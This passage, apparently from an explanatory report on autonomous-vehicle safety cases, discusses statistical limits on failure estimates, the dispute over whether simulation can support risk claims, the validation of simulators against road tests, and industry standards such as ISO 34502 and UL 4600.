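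If the developer knows nothing about the shape of the distribution, the guarantee is much weaker. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of an error at least k standard deviations above the average to 1/(1 + k²). For k = 4 that is 1 in 17, or 5.9%, which is hardly better than counting. Both this limit and the figure of 1 in 30,000 for a normal distribution are valid only if the standard deviation is known exactly. Moving from 1 in 17 towards 1 in 30,000 requires engineering knowledge, such as evidence that nothing about these brakes and roads could produce a much larger error.

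The engineering argument can also be wrong. If an assessor is 97.5% confident in the simulated failure rate, 90% confident in the limit on hidden failures, and certain of the other side-claims, the chance that at least one of these is wrong is at most 12.5%. Confidence in the parent claim is then at least 87.5%.

### Can simulation support a risk estimate?

Researchers disagree about how far simulation can support a claim about failure rates, as opposed to helping developers find faults. Guidance from the University of York allows simulation to contribute significantly to a safety case if the developer validates its fidelity and shows that its results are representative. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) supports this position by deriving bounds on a robot's real failure probability from simulated failures and a limit, α, on how far simulation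 and reality can differ. The calculation is sound if α is correct, but the developer still has to justify α, which is the same task as setting a limit on the number of hidden failures.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that testing selected scenarios resembles debugging, while driving in randomly encountered conditions is better suited to deciding whether a system is acceptable. Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. In a study of large IBM systems that they cite, more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

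Selected scenarios are not always better than random tests at finding important faults. Suppose a developer divides driving into 100 kinds of encounter and runs ten tests of each. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 5% of encounters of one kind. The ten tests of that kind have a 40% chance of exposing it. If that kind makes up 0.1% of real encounters, 1,000 tests drawn at random from real encounters would have only a 5% chance. But if it makes up 20%, the random tests would almost certainly expose the fault, and fixing it would prevent 200 times as many failures.

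Supporters of simulation can reply that this objection concerns the choice of tests. A simulator can draw scenarios in their natural proportions, or use different proportions and correct for them, as the Michigan researchers did. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can support a risk estimate if the developer knows how often each scenario occurs. They also propose checking whether simulated and real tests give similar failure rates.

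In an invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) lead to a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). These rates are too far apart to show with 95% confidence that the true difference is below two percentage points. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which is close enough to pass this test. The developer then simulates 50,000 scenarios and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

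That interval describes the simulated rate. If the real rate can differ from it by up to two percentage points, the real rate could be anything from about 0.7% to 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios alone put it between about 1.8% and 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones have not narrowed the range. Zhao and colleagues recognise a related problem. When failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so the check may approve a simulator that also misses them. They therefore want to combine the test results with evidence about the physical models and the quality of the simulator's development, but leave the full calculation to future work.

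Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar approach in their template for sensors that use machine learning. The developer bases initial confidence on evidence from the development process, then updates it with real and simulated trials. They call the side-claim that justifies combining this evidence "extremely important and technically challenging". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if a vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. But the same paper notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. Those expectations are therefore especially hard to justify for camera software.

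Industry standards give these arguments a structure but do not settle the dispute. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving. UL 4600 sets objectives for a safety case without prescribing exactly how to meet them, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Koopman told a committee of the US Congress that he is the primary author of UL 4600 (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). A developer using any of these standards would still have to show that its own simulator was accurate enough for its own claim.

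Developers can also rely less on simulation at the start by making a more limited safety claim. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys in stages and initially predicts safe operation only over a limited future period. Simulation has to support only this first prediction, and failure-free driving then supplies more of the evidence for stronger ones. Deploying in stages limits the harm if the first prediction is wrong, but the people sharing the road with the first cars still bear that risk.
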